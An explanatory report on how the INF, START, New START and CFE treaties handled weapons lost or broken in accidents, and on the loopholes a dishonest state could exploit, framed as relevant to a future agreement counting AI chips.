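# Arms control rules for weapons lost or broken in accidents, and their use for AI chips

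## How treaties count weapons and take them off the count

Treaties that limit the number of weapons depend on a running count. Each party declares how many missiles, launchers, tanks or aircraft it holds, tells the other parties when a number changes, and accepts some form of checking. When an accident destroys a weapon, such as a missile that burns on its transporter or a bomber that crashes on a training flight, the owner asks the other parties to remove the weapon from its total. They must decide whether to believe the owner based on its message and perhaps a satellite picture. If they reject a true report, the destroyed weapon still counts against the owner's limit and the owner cannot replace it. If they accept a false one, the owner keeps a working weapon outside the count.

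The same difficulty would arise under an agreement that counted AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. If a holder could take a chip off the count just by reporting it broken, it could hide a working chip. Arms control negotiators had to solve the same problem for weapons, and much of what they worked out is in four treaties, none of which now limits the forces of the United States and Russia.

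### The four treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 8 December 1987, banned all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, nuclear or conventional, along with their launchers. The two countries had 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years to destroy the rest, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message from the President of the United States* (1988). The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017). The treaty later extended to 12 Soviet successor states, and inspections ended in 2001. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, accusing Russia of fielding a banned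 cruise missile, which Russia denies.

START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 31 July 1991, let the United States and the Soviet Union each deploy 1,600 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) and heavy bombers. The ICBMs could be in silos or on mobile launchers. Together, each side's missiles and bombers could carry 6,000 warheads, as the treaty counted them. The parties gave each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted at that number even if it carried fewer. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took part in carrying out the treaty alongside Russia and the United States. START expired on 5 December 2009 after 15 years of implementation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

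New START, between the United States and Russia, replaced it. It entered into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The third limit came late in the negotiations. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that it was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill. The parties extended the treaty once, in 2021, for five years. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Russia also halted the required data exchanges, though both governments said they still observed the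 numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). New START ended on 5 February 2026 with no successor. When the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

Unlike the other treaties here, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) covered ordinary military equipment and had many parties. NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed it in November 1990, and it came into force two years later. It set the same ceilings for each alliance in the area between the Atlantic and the Urals. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments* lists these as 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery systems, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000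 attack helicopters. The Soviet successor states divided the Soviet share among themselves in 1992, with Russia allowed 6,400 tanks and Ukraine 4,080.

As of late 2026, CFE still formally exists but constrains almost none of the large armies it was written for. Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and completed its withdrawal on 7 November 2023. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (Sullivan, 2023) announced that the United States would suspend all its CFE obligations from 7 December 2023. The other NATO parties also announced a suspension, "for as long as necessary". According to the Arms Control Association, individual states may still exchange data voluntarily. In September 2026 Ukraine suspended a related 1996 document, which had set separate limits for the treaty's flank zone.

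### The declared count and the means of checking it

All four treaties used much the same procedures, starting with a database. Under INF, each side declared the numbers, locations and characteristics of its missiles as of 1 November 1987, with site diagrams and photographs, and inspectors checked the declarations on site in 1988. Under New START, the parties exchanged their first full set of data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and updated it every six months.

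Between these exchanges, the two sides kept the database current through notifications, which are formal messages about changes in counted items. INF required one each time a missile or launcher moved. New START generally allowed five days to report a change. If a crew lifted a missile out of its silo for maintenance, for example, both the missile and the silo became "non-deployed", and the owner had to notify the other side within that time. The other side then changed its own records to match. The messages went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, a pair of communication offices that Washington and Moscow agreed in September 1987 to set up. Reports of burnt missiles went through the same centers, and START covered them in the same paragraph of its notification rules as routine data changes.

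New START also tied each database entry to a particular object through a unique identifier, a non-repeating combination of letters and numbers that the owner applied to every ICBM, SLBM and heavy bomber. A loss report could therefore specify which missile was gone, and if that missile later turned up at a base, the report was false. The identifier does not help if the owner removes it or keeps the missile where no inspector goes.

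Inspectors checked the declarations by sampling. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight of a second type. INF began with 20 short-notice inspections a year and tapered to ten. Inspectors at a declared site could confirm that the declared items were there and that there were no undeclared ones. They could not establish that a missile no longer existed, because an empty space at a missile base could mean either that the missile had burned or that someone had secretly driven it away.

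The remaining tool was national technical means, the treaties' term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They also promised not to conceal weapons from them, except in normal operations such as the use of shelters at missile bases. INF also required the Soviet Union to open the roofs of its garages for the SS-25, a permitted missile, up to six times a year during the elimination period, so that the United States could check by satellite that no banned SS-20s were inside.

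START relied on satellites to verify the destruction of some weapons and on inspectors for others. It gave no right to inspect the destruction of silos, because silos are fixed in place and satellites could watch the whole process. Mobile missiles and their launchers are easy to move and hide, so START required inspectors to watch their destruction in person. Each treaty also had a standing commission where a party could raise doubts that neither satellites nor inspectors could settle.

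### What a false report of loss gains

How much a party would gain by lying about a loss depends on what the treaty requires. The four treaties impose three kinds of obligation: a ban, a ceiling that allows replacement, and a duty to cut a set number of weapons.

INF banned both sides from possessing any missile of the class once the elimination periods had ended. A party that falsely reported ten missiles burnt and hid them would have had ten while its rival had none, and the rival could not lawfully have built any to match. But the rival could have proved a violation by finding a single missile, without an accurate count, because no number above zero was legal. INF also prohibited new production and flight tests, so hidden missiles would have aged without being tested in flights that satellites might have seen.

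START and New START set ceilings and let each side modernise and replace its weapons beneath them, so a loss frees a place that the owner may fill. Suppose a party at New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers falsely reports ten missiles destroyed in a fire and deploys ten new ones. It would then declare 700 but have 710. A party at 650 would gain much less from the same lie, because it could have deployed ten more openly. The hidden missiles would also need launchers, which New START counted separately, so a useful deception would have to cover both.

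CFE combined ceilings with a duty to cut. A state whose declared holdings were above its limit had a reduction liability, the number of items it had to destroy or otherwise remove to reach the limit. For example, a state with 1,000 tanks and a limit of 800 has to remove 200. If tanks lost in accidents count toward the 200, the state can invent 50 accidents, keep 50 working tanks it should have destroyed, and finish the reduction period with 850. The temptation to invent losses is strongest while the cuts are under way. Once a state has reached its limit, CFE works like START, and a false loss lets the state add one replacement.

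In all of these cases, a party that cheats ends up with a hidden surplus equal to the number of false reports. The cases differ in when the surplus is useful and how easily the other side can prove the cheating. Under a ban, every hidden item is valuable, and finding one proves the violation. Cheating is harder to prove under a ceiling, because the other side has to show that the total is too high or that a particular "lost" item still exists.

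### The ways off the count

A treaty that counts items also needs rules for removing them from the count, or the parties would argue over every retirement. START's rules were in a protocol, which the US government described in *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination*. The main ways to remove an item were as follows.

| Exit under START | What it covered | What the owner did | What the other side could check |
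|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Mobile-launched ICBMs, launchers, heavy bombers | Gave notice, then destroyed the item by prescribed steps | Inspectors for mobile missiles and their launchers; satellites for silos |
| Conversion | Heavy bombers | Altered the aircraft so that it could no longer carry certain weapons | Inspection within 20 days of the aircraft's arrival at a viewing site |
| Flight test | Mobile-launched ICBMs | Gave advance notice and launched the missile | The launch, by satellite and other sensors |
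| Static test (firing or dissection on the ground) | Mobile-launched ICBMs and their first stages | Gave notice, then eliminated the remains | Inspection of the remains |
| Static display, as in a museum | Missiles, launchers, heavy bombers | Made the item unusable and gave notice | Inspection within 30 days |
| Accidental loss | Mobile-launched ICBMs, launchers, heavy bombers | Gave notice | No inspection under this rule |
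| Disablement beyond repair | The same items as for accidental loss | Gave notice, then eliminated the item | Inspection, where the elimination rules provided for it |

Elimination, a completed test or accidental loss permanently removed an item from the treaty's counts. Other changes only moved it to a different category. A converted bomber still counted, but in a category with looser limits. A missile on static display left the main count and fell under a separate limit on displays, and an owner who took it down had to destroy it.

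Mobile-launched ICBMs appear throughout the table, while silo and submarine missiles mostly do not. START did not limit how many silo and submarine missiles a party kept in storage, so it counted them by their launchers. A fire that destroyed a silo missile but spared the silo therefore did not lower the party's count. START did limit stored mobile missiles, so each one had to be removed from the count individually, and a party could have gained by falsely reporting one lost.

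The other treaties had similar lists. INF allowed a party to dispose of up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them in the first six months, and it had provisions for static display and for "loss or accidental destruction". New START kept a section on other means of removal from accountability and simplified much of the rest. The Congressional Research Service judged its elimination rules "far less demanding" than START's.

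START's negotiators wrote conversion procedures only for changes that reduced how much a bomber counted under the treaty. Refitting a bomber that carried shorter-range nuclear weapons so that it could carry long-range cruise missiles was legal, but it had no procedure because it moved the aircraft into a category that counted for more. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination* explains that there was "no cheating scenario that makes sense" in falsely claiming to have made this change.

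By that logic, an accidental loss should have required as much checking as any other exit, since it takes an item off the count entirely. Yet it is the only exit in the table that required neither advance notice nor an object for the other side to examine. Under START, the party that owned an item decided whether it was lost, and the item stopped counting from the date that party gave.

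## Reporting a weapon lost in an accident

START covered accidents in two sentences of the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*. The party that possessed an item judged whether it had been lost, and the item stopped counting from "the date or assumed date of the accidental loss" given in the notification.

New START kept most of this arrangement. INF let the other side visit the accident site. CFE limited how many accidents a state could claim and required it to send documents afterwards. All four rules are short, and their effect depends heavily on details such as when the deadline starts or whether the message has to identify a particular weapon.

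### START: the owner's judgment

START's accident rule gave the other side no right to inspect the accident site, although INF, which the same two governments had signed three and a half years earlier, did. One probable reason is that START dealt with wreckage separately, under its rule for items disabled beyond repair. That left accidental loss for cases with little or nothing to inspect, such as a bomber on the sea floor. But the owner decided which rule applied, and an owner that chose accidental loss did not have to show that there was no wreckage.

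The timing also favoured the owner. When a party destroyed a silo on purpose, START kept counting the silo as if it held a deployed missile until the crew had dug it out or blown it up to the required depth. An item lost in an accident stopped counting from the date of the loss, and the owner supplied that date. Suppose a party at the limit of 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers loses a bomber over the ocean on 1 March, puts a new one into service on 3 March and reports the loss on 5 March. From 3 to 5 March the other side would count 1,601. After the notification, its records would show that the party had never gone above 1,600. This is sensible if the bomber really was lost on 1 March, but a dishonest owner could use the same clause to excuse an existing excess by reporting a loss and dating it a few days back.

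The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items* lists fourteen kinds of item covered by the rule, including mobile missiles, silos, training launchers, shelters for mobile launchers and weapons on static display. A single accident could therefore change several entries in the database. If a shelter burned down with a loaded launcher inside, the owner would lose a missile, its canister, the launcher and the shelter. START counted a submarine's missiles by its launch tubes, so the loss of a submarine with 16 tubes, carrying a type of missile that counted as eight warheads, would take 16 missiles and 128 warheads off its owner's totals.

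START's *Protocol on Notifications* set the deadline and contents of the message. A party had to report a change in its counted items within five days of the change. Each message gave the number and type of the items, their location, and the date, as well as the unique identifier data for a mobile missile. For an accidental loss, the owner had to state the approximate or assumed location, the assumed date, and the circumstances "if such circumstances are known". An owner could therefore report a loss without having found anything or being able to explain what happened.

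It is not entirely clear when the five days began. The US commentary on these rules, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, counts them from the event. On that reading, if a bomber disappeared on a Monday and the search went on for two weeks, the owner would have had to report the loss while still looking or report it late. The allowance for assumed dates and places suggests that the negotiators expected early and incomplete reports. But START also let the owner judge whether an item was lost, so an owner could argue that no change had occurred until it made that judgment. The accident rule did not cover lost items that were later found. Presumably the owner would have had to report the recovery as a further change within five days.

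According to the same commentary, one notification was enough for each event, as long as it allowed the other side to correct every database entry the event affected. The owner of the burnt shelter would have sent one notification covering four items.

When a party reported the loss of a mobile missile, the other side already had a history of that missile. Within 30 days of START's entry into force, each party had to list the unique identifier and location of every mobile missile it owned. It had to report the identifier again within 48 hours after a stored missile finished moving between sites or a deployed missile and its launcher finished moving to a new base. If a road-mobile launcher travelled outside its deployment area during such a move, the party had to report its position at least once every four days. Within eight hours of the end of an exercise in which launchers had dispersed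 from their bases, the party had to say how many had not returned. For each road-mobile launcher that had not returned, it had to give the location and the reason, unless it was providing transport for inspectors to go there.

A launcher that burned during an exercise could therefore come to the other side's attention well before the five days were up. A claim that a missile had burned at one base would look odd if the last report had placed it at another. These comparisons could expose a careless lie, but they could not show that a missile had burned, and a careful liar would pick a missile and a place that matched the earlier reports.

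Satellites offered a more direct check. According to the US commentary, START's notifications served partly to help each side understand what its satellites detected. If a report gave the place and date of a fire, analysts could check that week's pictures for scorched ground, a damaged building or recovery vehicles. This method works poorly for a missile that burned inside a building, and hardly at all when the owner can give only an assumed location at sea.

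START also let a party suspend its notifications during an "operational dispersal", when it scattered its forces in a crisis to protect them. The party still had to report missile launches and any planned eliminations that continued, but these exceptions did not cover accidents. A party that lost a missile during a dispersal could apparently wait until it was over to report the loss, and a hidden missile would have been most useful at such a time.

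If the accident happened at a declared missile base, inspectors could still go there under the ordinary inspection rules, but their count would match the owner's revised figure whether or not the report was true.

### New START: a loss that counted as an elimination

New START covered accidents under its general rule on elimination, which required the owner to make a weapon inoperable so that it could no longer serve as a strategic weapon. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that a weapon lost in an accident already met this requirement. The analysis does not repeat START's phrase about the owner's judgment, but it gives the decision to no one else, so in practice the owner decided.

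The deadline was again five days after the event. The message had to give the number and type of the items, their location with geographic coordinates, the date, and the unique identifier if the item had one. The analysis mentions no separate duty to describe the circumstances of an accident, as START had required when the owner knew them.

The two treaties may also have differed on when a lost weapon stopped counting toward the limits. Under START, it stopped counting from the date of the accident. Under New START, according to the US analysis, an individual weapon left the treaty through elimination "and notification thereof". On that reading, a lost weapon counted until its owner reported the loss, so a party that replaced a lost bomber before reporting it could have been over its limit for two days. This would have given owners a reason to report quickly and kept them from backdating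 a loss to cover an excess.

Under New START, an owner that planned to eliminate a solid-fuel missile by burning out its first-stage motor then had to cut the casing in two or make a hole in it at least a metre wide. The remains were normally open to inspection for 30 days and visible to satellites for 60. The analysis describes none of these duties for a motor that burned by accident, so whether the loss was checked depended on how the owner described the fire.

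New START gave its parties less reason to lie about losing missiles than about losing launchers or bombers. Stored missiles were listed in the treaty's database, but their number was not limited, so a party that wanted ten spares could keep and declare them. Falsely reporting them burnt would only have hidden where they were. Each launcher and bomber, however, counted toward the limit of 800, so falsely reporting one lost made room for another. Unlike missiles and bombers, launchers carried no unique identifier, so a report that a mobile launcher had burned could not be tied to a particular vehicle.

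### INF: a right to visit the site

The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* lists accidents under "Other Types of Elimination", next to static display. If a party lost an item in an accident, or an accident destroyed one, it had 48 hours to notify the other side that the item "has been eliminated". The notice had to include the type of item, its approximate or assumed location and the circumstances. The other side then had the right to inspect "the specific point at which the accident occurred" to gain confidence that the item no longer existed.

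The rule applied to every item the treaty listed for elimination. For the Soviet SS-20, this meant the missile, its launch canister, its transport vehicle, its launcher and the launcher's shelter. The list also included training missiles and separate missile stages.

Inspectors could learn a good deal from a visit when there was wreckage. INF's rules for burning solid-fuel missiles on purpose required the owner to crush or destroy any nozzles and motor cases that survived the fire, so the negotiators evidently expected this to happen sometimes. Inspectors who arrived soon after an accidental fire could look for the same parts and check whether damage to the ground and nearby vehicles fitted the owner's account. The owner had to name the place within two days, which left it little time to prepare a false scene.

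The right to inspect had gaps. The message could give an assumed location, so if a missile was reported lost with a transport ship, inspectors would find only open water at the site. The paragraph on accidents sets no deadline for the visit, although the next paragraph gives 60 days for inspecting an item on static display. It also does not specify what happens if the inspectors find nothing. In a planned elimination, the owner's representative and the leader of the inspection team both confirmed in writing that the work was complete. The accident rule has no such step, and the owner had already reported the item as eliminated by the time inspectors arrived.

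The message did not have to identify the individual missile. Under START this would have been a serious omission, because a missile found later might have been a lawful one that looked the same. It mattered less under INF's ban, because no missile of the class would be lawful after the elimination periods ended.

Under INF, each side declared its missiles at the start and inspectors could watch the planned eliminations, so at the end the declared missiles and the destroyed ones should match. If a party declared 100 missiles and inspectors saw 97 destroyed, three reported accidents would account for the rest. Unless inspectors had visited the accident sites, they would have only the owner's word for those three losses.

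### CFE: credit for accidents, up to a cap

CFE's accident rule had a narrower purpose, which was to settle whether accidental losses could lower a state's reduction liability, the number of weapons it had to remove. States with too many weapons had 40 months to remove the surplus, and in that time some of their aircraft would crash and some of their vehicles would burn in training. All the parties were receptive to giving "credit" for such losses, according to the US commentary on CFE's reduction rules, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol*. The negotiators attached conditions that START, signed eight months later, did not have.

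Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, the state had to notify all other parties within seven days of the accident and give the type of item, the date, the approximate location and the circumstances. It got credit for the item only if it met this deadline, so on a strict reading, a state that took ten days to establish that an aircraft had crashed would get none. Unlike START, CFE's accident rule has no provision for an assumed date or place.

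The state then had 90 days from its notification to send the other parties documentary evidence, "such as a report of the investigation". They could compare this fuller account with the state's first message and with what they knew from other sources. No other rule in the four treaties required a state to support an accident report with documents. But the state claiming the credit wrote the report itself, and the accident rule gave other parties no right to visit the crash site or examine the wreck.

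If there were "ambiguities relating to the accident", the reduction was not complete until the parties had resolved them, so delay worked against the state claiming the accident. Suppose a state has to remove 2,000 tanks. Near the end of the 40 months it has destroyed 1,850 and claimed the other 150 as accidental losses, but questions about 20 of the claims are unresolved. It is 20 tanks short, and must either answer the questions or destroy 20 more tanks. Under START, an item left the count when its owner reported the loss, and the other side could raise doubts only afterwards.

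The protocol does not define "ambiguity" or specify who decides whether one exists. A party with little evidence or a political grievance might therefore have delayed an honest claim. The treaty's standing commission, the Joint Consultative Group, was the natural place to settle such a dispute.

According to the US commentary, the rule on evidence did not require photographs because many aircraft crash at sea, where there is nothing to photograph. The negotiators worded the rule so that states would still receive credit for these "splashes". This reason is sound for aircraft, but the same wording applies to all five categories of equipment. A state that reported a tank burnt on a training range could easily have photographed it, but had no obligation to. The negotiators could have required photographs wherever the state had access to the wreck, with an exception for losses at sea.

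The last condition capped how far accidents could reduce a state's liability. In each category of equipment, the limit was 1.5 percent of the maximum holdings that the state had notified when it signed the treaty. A state that had notified a maximum of 10,000 tanks could claim at most 150. The cap did not depend on how many tanks the state actually had, so a state that needed to come down from 12,000 tanks to 10,000 could still claim only 150 and had to remove the other 1,850 by other means.

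The cap also applied to states that reported honestly. Suppose the same state really loses 400 tanks in accidents, perhaps because a depot burns down, and now holds 11,600. It receives credit for only 150 of the lost tanks, so it must still remove 1,850. That leaves it with 9,750, which is 250 below its limit. It may later add 250 tanks to reach the limit, but it will have destroyed 250 more working tanks than necessary.

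For small forces, the cap could remove the credit altogether. A state with a maximum of 60 attack helicopters would have been entitled to 0.9 helicopters, which in practice means none. CFE's allowance for static display avoided this by permitting one percent or eight items, whichever was greater, but the accident rule has no such minimum.

The parties agreed to apply the rule provisionally from the day of signature, before the rest of the reduction system took effect. The US commentary describes this rule as the only provision that gave credit for reductions made before the treaty entered into force. Accidents over roughly five years could thus count toward the 1.5 percent cap, or about three items per thousand each year. The same allowance applied to tanks and combat aircraft. Since aircraft are more likely to be total losses in routine training, an air force would probably have reached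 its cap sooner than a tank army if both reported losses honestly.

CFE's rule on target drones suggests that the negotiators capped accident losses to make up for the lack of an explicit right to inspect them. A state could dispose of up to 200 surplus combat aircraft by having its own forces shoot them down in flight. According to the US commentary, the parties could not agree on an explicit right to inspect this, so they limited the number of aircraft and required a notification, documents within 90 days and the resolution of any ambiguities. The accident rule combines the same measures. Accidents and target drones were also the only forms of destruction that could take place away from the designated reduction sites, where inspectors had a right to be present. The commentary does not give this reason for the accident cap.

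That is probably not the whole explanation, because CFE also capped ways of removing weapons from the count that inspectors could attend. It limited how many weapons a state could put on static display, and a state could turn no more than 2.5 percent of its maximum tank holdings into ground targets. The negotiators seem to have wanted states to destroy most of the surplus outright, even when the alternatives were open to inspection. A state could also sometimes claim a loss under a different allowance. If a drone survived an attempt to shoot it down and then crashed without its self-destruct mechanism, the state could, depending on the circumstances, claim it as an accident.

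### The four rules side by side

| | START | New START | INF | CFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided that the item was lost | The owner, in express terms | The owner, in practice | The owner, but the other side could visit the site | The owner, but unresolved ambiguities blocked the credit |
| Deadline for the notification | Five days | Five days | 48 hours | Seven days |
| Contents | Type, number, approximate or assumed place, assumed date, circumstances if known; unique identifier for mobile missiles | Type, number, place, date; unique identifier if the item had one | Type, approximate or assumed place, circumstances | Type, date, approximate place, circumstances |
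| Evidence afterwards | None | None | None | Documents within 90 days |
| Inspection under the accident rule | None | None | The point where the accident happened | None |
| Limit on claims | None | None | None | 1.5 percent of notified maximum holdings in each category |
| When the item stopped counting | On the date or assumed date of the loss | On loss and notification | On loss, which the treaty treated as elimination | On timely notification, with the claim open while ambiguities remained |

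### What a dishonest party could get away with

Under START, a party that wanted to cheat would have chosen a mobile missile. It would have reported a fire in a building at the base where earlier notifications had placed the missile, given the correct unique identifier, and moved the missile to an undeclared location. It could then have brought in a replacement. Nobody had a right to examine the ashes, and the rule did not limit how often a party could do this. In practice, too many reports would have seemed implausible, because the other side knew from its own experience how often missiles burn.

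Test-firing the hidden missile would have raised the question of where it had come from, and the missile was of little use without a launcher. A party could have reported the launcher lost in the same fire, in the same message as the missile, but it would then have had to store, maintain and perhaps exercise a large vehicle out of sight of satellites for years.

New START left much the same loophole, but for mobile launchers instead of missiles. Ten false reports would have allowed ten extra launchers, a little over one percent of the limit of 800. The other side might have cared less about the extra launchers than about discovering that the reports were false.

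Under INF, a party that falsely claimed a missile had burned in a forest would have needed to fake the evidence, because it had to expect inspectors to visit the spot and look for nozzles, motor cases and scorched ground. If it had burned a declared training missile there as a decoy, that missile would have been missing from another part of the accounts, since INF required the destruction of training missiles too. Exaggerating a genuine accident would have been easier. If a fire destroyed two missiles and the owner reported four, inspectors would have found real wreckage and would have had to work out from the fragments how many missiles it came from.

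CFE's cap on accident claims kept the gain from cheating small, and the other parties could calculate the maximum before they signed. In the previous section's example, a state with 1,000 tanks and a limit of 800 invented 50 accidents so that it could keep 850. The cap would have limited it to 12 false claims and 812 tanks. A state with a limit of 10,000 could have kept 10,150. If every member of one alliance had lied up to its cap in every category, the alliance could have exceeded its ceilings by at most about 300 tanks, 450 armoured combat vehicles, 300 artillery systems, 102 combat aircraft and 30 attack helicopters. These numbers are small compared with its ceilings, which were 20,000 for tanks and 6,800 for combat aircraft.

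Within the cap, though, CFE's checks were weak. A state willing to invent an accident could also have invented an investigation report. The state's notification gave the type of tank but no serial number, so a tank that had supposedly burned could have gone back to a unit and looked like any other of its type. Inspectors would have noticed it only if the unit had more tanks than the state had declared there. A mobile missile falsely reported lost under START was easier to detect later because it had a unique identifier.

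A claim that a weapon had sunk in deep water would have been the hardest to disprove under any of the four treaties. START accepted an assumed location, INF's inspectors could have visited only the surface of the water, and CFE's negotiators had deliberately allowed for aircraft lost at sea. The claim was believable for bombers, naval aircraft and submarines, which spend much of their time over or under the ocean. Tanks and road-mobile launchers seldom go near it, so a party that reported several lost at sea would have had to explain why they were there.

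## Weapons broken beyond repair but still in existence

Many accidents damage a weapon without destroying it. A missile may fall from a crane and crack its motor, or a bomber may run off a runway and break its fuselage. The owner may decide never to use the weapon again, but could still strip it for parts or change its mind and repair it, for example in a crisis. START had a separate rule for such items, directly after the rule on accidental losses.

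### START: the owner had to destroy what it called broken

As with a loss, the owner judged for itself that an item was "disabled beyond repair" and reported this in the same kind of message. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* then required it to eliminate the item, either where it lay or at a declared elimination facility. The owner had to follow the steps START prescribed for a working item of the same kind, and the other side had the inspection rights attached to those steps. For a mobile missile, inspectors could confirm the type, read the unique identifier and watch the destruction. For a silo, the other side had to rely on satellites.

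A disabled item still counted toward the treaty's limits. A general clause in the protocol releases an item only after the owner has completed the applicable procedures, which for a disabled item include elimination. The accident rule has its own clause releasing a lost item from the date of the loss, but the disablement rule has nothing similar. If a missile exploded in its silo and wrecked the silo, the silo would therefore have kept counting until a crew finished demolishing it, as in a planned elimination.

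Suppose two mobile missiles of the same type burn in separate fires on the same day. The owner reports the first as lost, so it stops counting immediately, and the second as disabled, so it keeps counting until inspectors have seen its remains destroyed. START required 30 days' notice before a planned elimination of mobile missiles. That requirement seems to have applied to disabled missiles too, in which case the second missile would have counted for at least another month.

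The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items* restates the two rules without explaining why the negotiators separated them, but there are good reasons to do so. An owner cannot cut up a bomber that lies on the sea floor, so a duty to eliminate it would have kept it in the treaty's count for as long as the treaty lasted. A wreck on land can be cut up, and it needs to be, because "beyond repair" is partly a judgment about money and effort. An owner that judged a repair too expensive in peacetime might judge differently in a crisis.

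Compulsory destruction also meant that an owner gained nothing by falsely reporting a working missile as disabled, whereas an owner that falsely reported it as lost could keep it. START could therefore let the owner decide whether a missile was disabled with little risk, without requiring an engineer's report or giving the other side a right to dispute the diagnosis.

The weakness was that the owner chose which of the two rules applied. The protocol does not define "lost", and it applies the word even to silos, so the term seems to cover more than missing items. An owner with a badly burnt missile might therefore have called it lost because so little remained, and kept any parts that survived.

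The permission to destroy an item where it lay was unusual, since mobile missiles and their launchers normally had to go to a declared elimination facility. The exception was probably made for safety. Soviet negotiators had argued that taking even an undamaged Soviet solid-fuel missile out of its canister was dangerous because the propellant was unstable, and moving a damaged one would have been riskier. If an item was destroyed in place, inspectors might have had to travel to a roadside or a burnt-out shelter to watch.

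### New START: too expensive to repair

New START dropped the duty to destroy weapons that were disabled beyond repair. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, such a weapon already met the treaty's requirement for elimination, as a lost one did. The analysis describes no duty to cut up the wreck or leave it in the open.

The analysis also interprets disablement beyond repair broadly, to include cases in which "considerable financial costs" make recovery or repair impractical. A bomber that mechanics could restore at very high cost could therefore be dropped from the count while still standing in a hangar. This fits awkwardly with New START's general standard that an eliminated weapon can no longer be used as a strategic weapon. If the owner later found the money, it could have restored an aircraft that the other side had already removed from its records.

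Weapons that were not broken faced a stricter rule. An owner had to make a missile inoperable before putting it in a museum, or a bomber inoperable before using it as a ground trainer, but it did not have to make the same bomber inoperable when reporting it as too expensive to repair.

Both governments wanted a simpler and cheaper verification system than START's, and treating lost and disabled weapons alike helped achieve that. The risk that an owner would replace a damaged weapon and then repair it was probably small for bombers, which are large, had unique identifiers, and would have had to fly to be of much use. The risk was greater for mobile launchers, which had no identifiers and could have been repaired indoors.

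### Weapons that were only partly destroyed

Deliberate destruction creates a similar problem, because it takes time and someone has to decide when the item stops counting. Under START, mobile missiles and their launchers counted until inspectors had watched the last step of their destruction. START needed no deadline for finishing, because an owner that stopped halfway had a useless missile that still used up part of its allowance.

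START stopped counting a bomber as soon as a crew had cut off its tail at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint. The crew still had to remove the wings and cut the fuselage in two, and the owner had 60 days to finish. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Conversion or Elimination of Items* explains that without a time limit, there could be many aircraft that no longer counted but did not yet meet the elimination requirements. A party could then have cut the tails off 40 bombers in a week, deployed 40 replacements, and kept the 40 nearly complete airframes in case it wanted to rebuild them.

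The 60-day limit kept this stock small. An owner that began dismantling one bomber every three days would have had at most about 20 partly dismantled aircraft at any time. All of them had to stay visible to satellites, and the remains of each had to lie in the open for 90 days after the work ended, unless inspectors came sooner.

It is unclear how the 60-day rule worked for a bomber disabled in an accident. Under the bomber rules, an aircraft stops counting when its tail comes off, but under the general clause on disabled items, an item stops counting only when the procedures are complete. On a strict reading of that clause, a crashed bomber would have counted until the last cut, longer than a working one.

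A submarine's launch tubes also stopped counting partway through dismantling, once the shipyard had removed the hatches and the parts of the superstructure above them. The owner then had 270 days to cut out the whole missile section, or 180 days if it chose to remove the tubes and the surrounding hull instead. In the second case, the submarine had to stay visible for at least ten days after the owner reported that the work was finished. According to the US commentary, this was to stop a party from keeping the ribs of the missile compartment or starting to rebuild it before the observation ended.

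Firing a missile on a test stand also destroyed only part of it. The fuel burnt, but the motor case and nozzle remained, and the owner had to eliminate them under inspection. An owner that dissected a missile, removing its propellant in segments for testing, had to send a notification each time it removed a segment. These rules were stricter than the accident rule, even though a motor may look much the same after burning on a test stand as after burning in a shed. New START relaxed them, so that firing the first stage on a test stand was enough to remove the missile from the count.

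CFE produced the largest stock of half-destroyed weapons, because it let states turn some of their surplus tanks and armoured combat vehicles into civilian machines such as bulldozers, cranes and fire engines. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Reduction* describes this option as mainly of interest to the Soviet Union. A state first disabled the vehicle by cutting up the gun and removing part of the hull's armour at a reduction site, where inspectors could be present, and converted it to civilian use later.

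The Soviet Union argued that a vehicle should count as reduced after the first stage of conversion, which would make it easier for the Soviet Union to meet its reduction liability within 40 months. The other parties accepted this with conditions. A state converting a vehicle had to keep listing it in its regular data exchanges until the conversion was finished. If the state abandoned the conversion, it had to destroy the vehicle within the time allowed for converting it. Other states could inspect the finished conversions, but no state had to accept more than ten such inspections a year.

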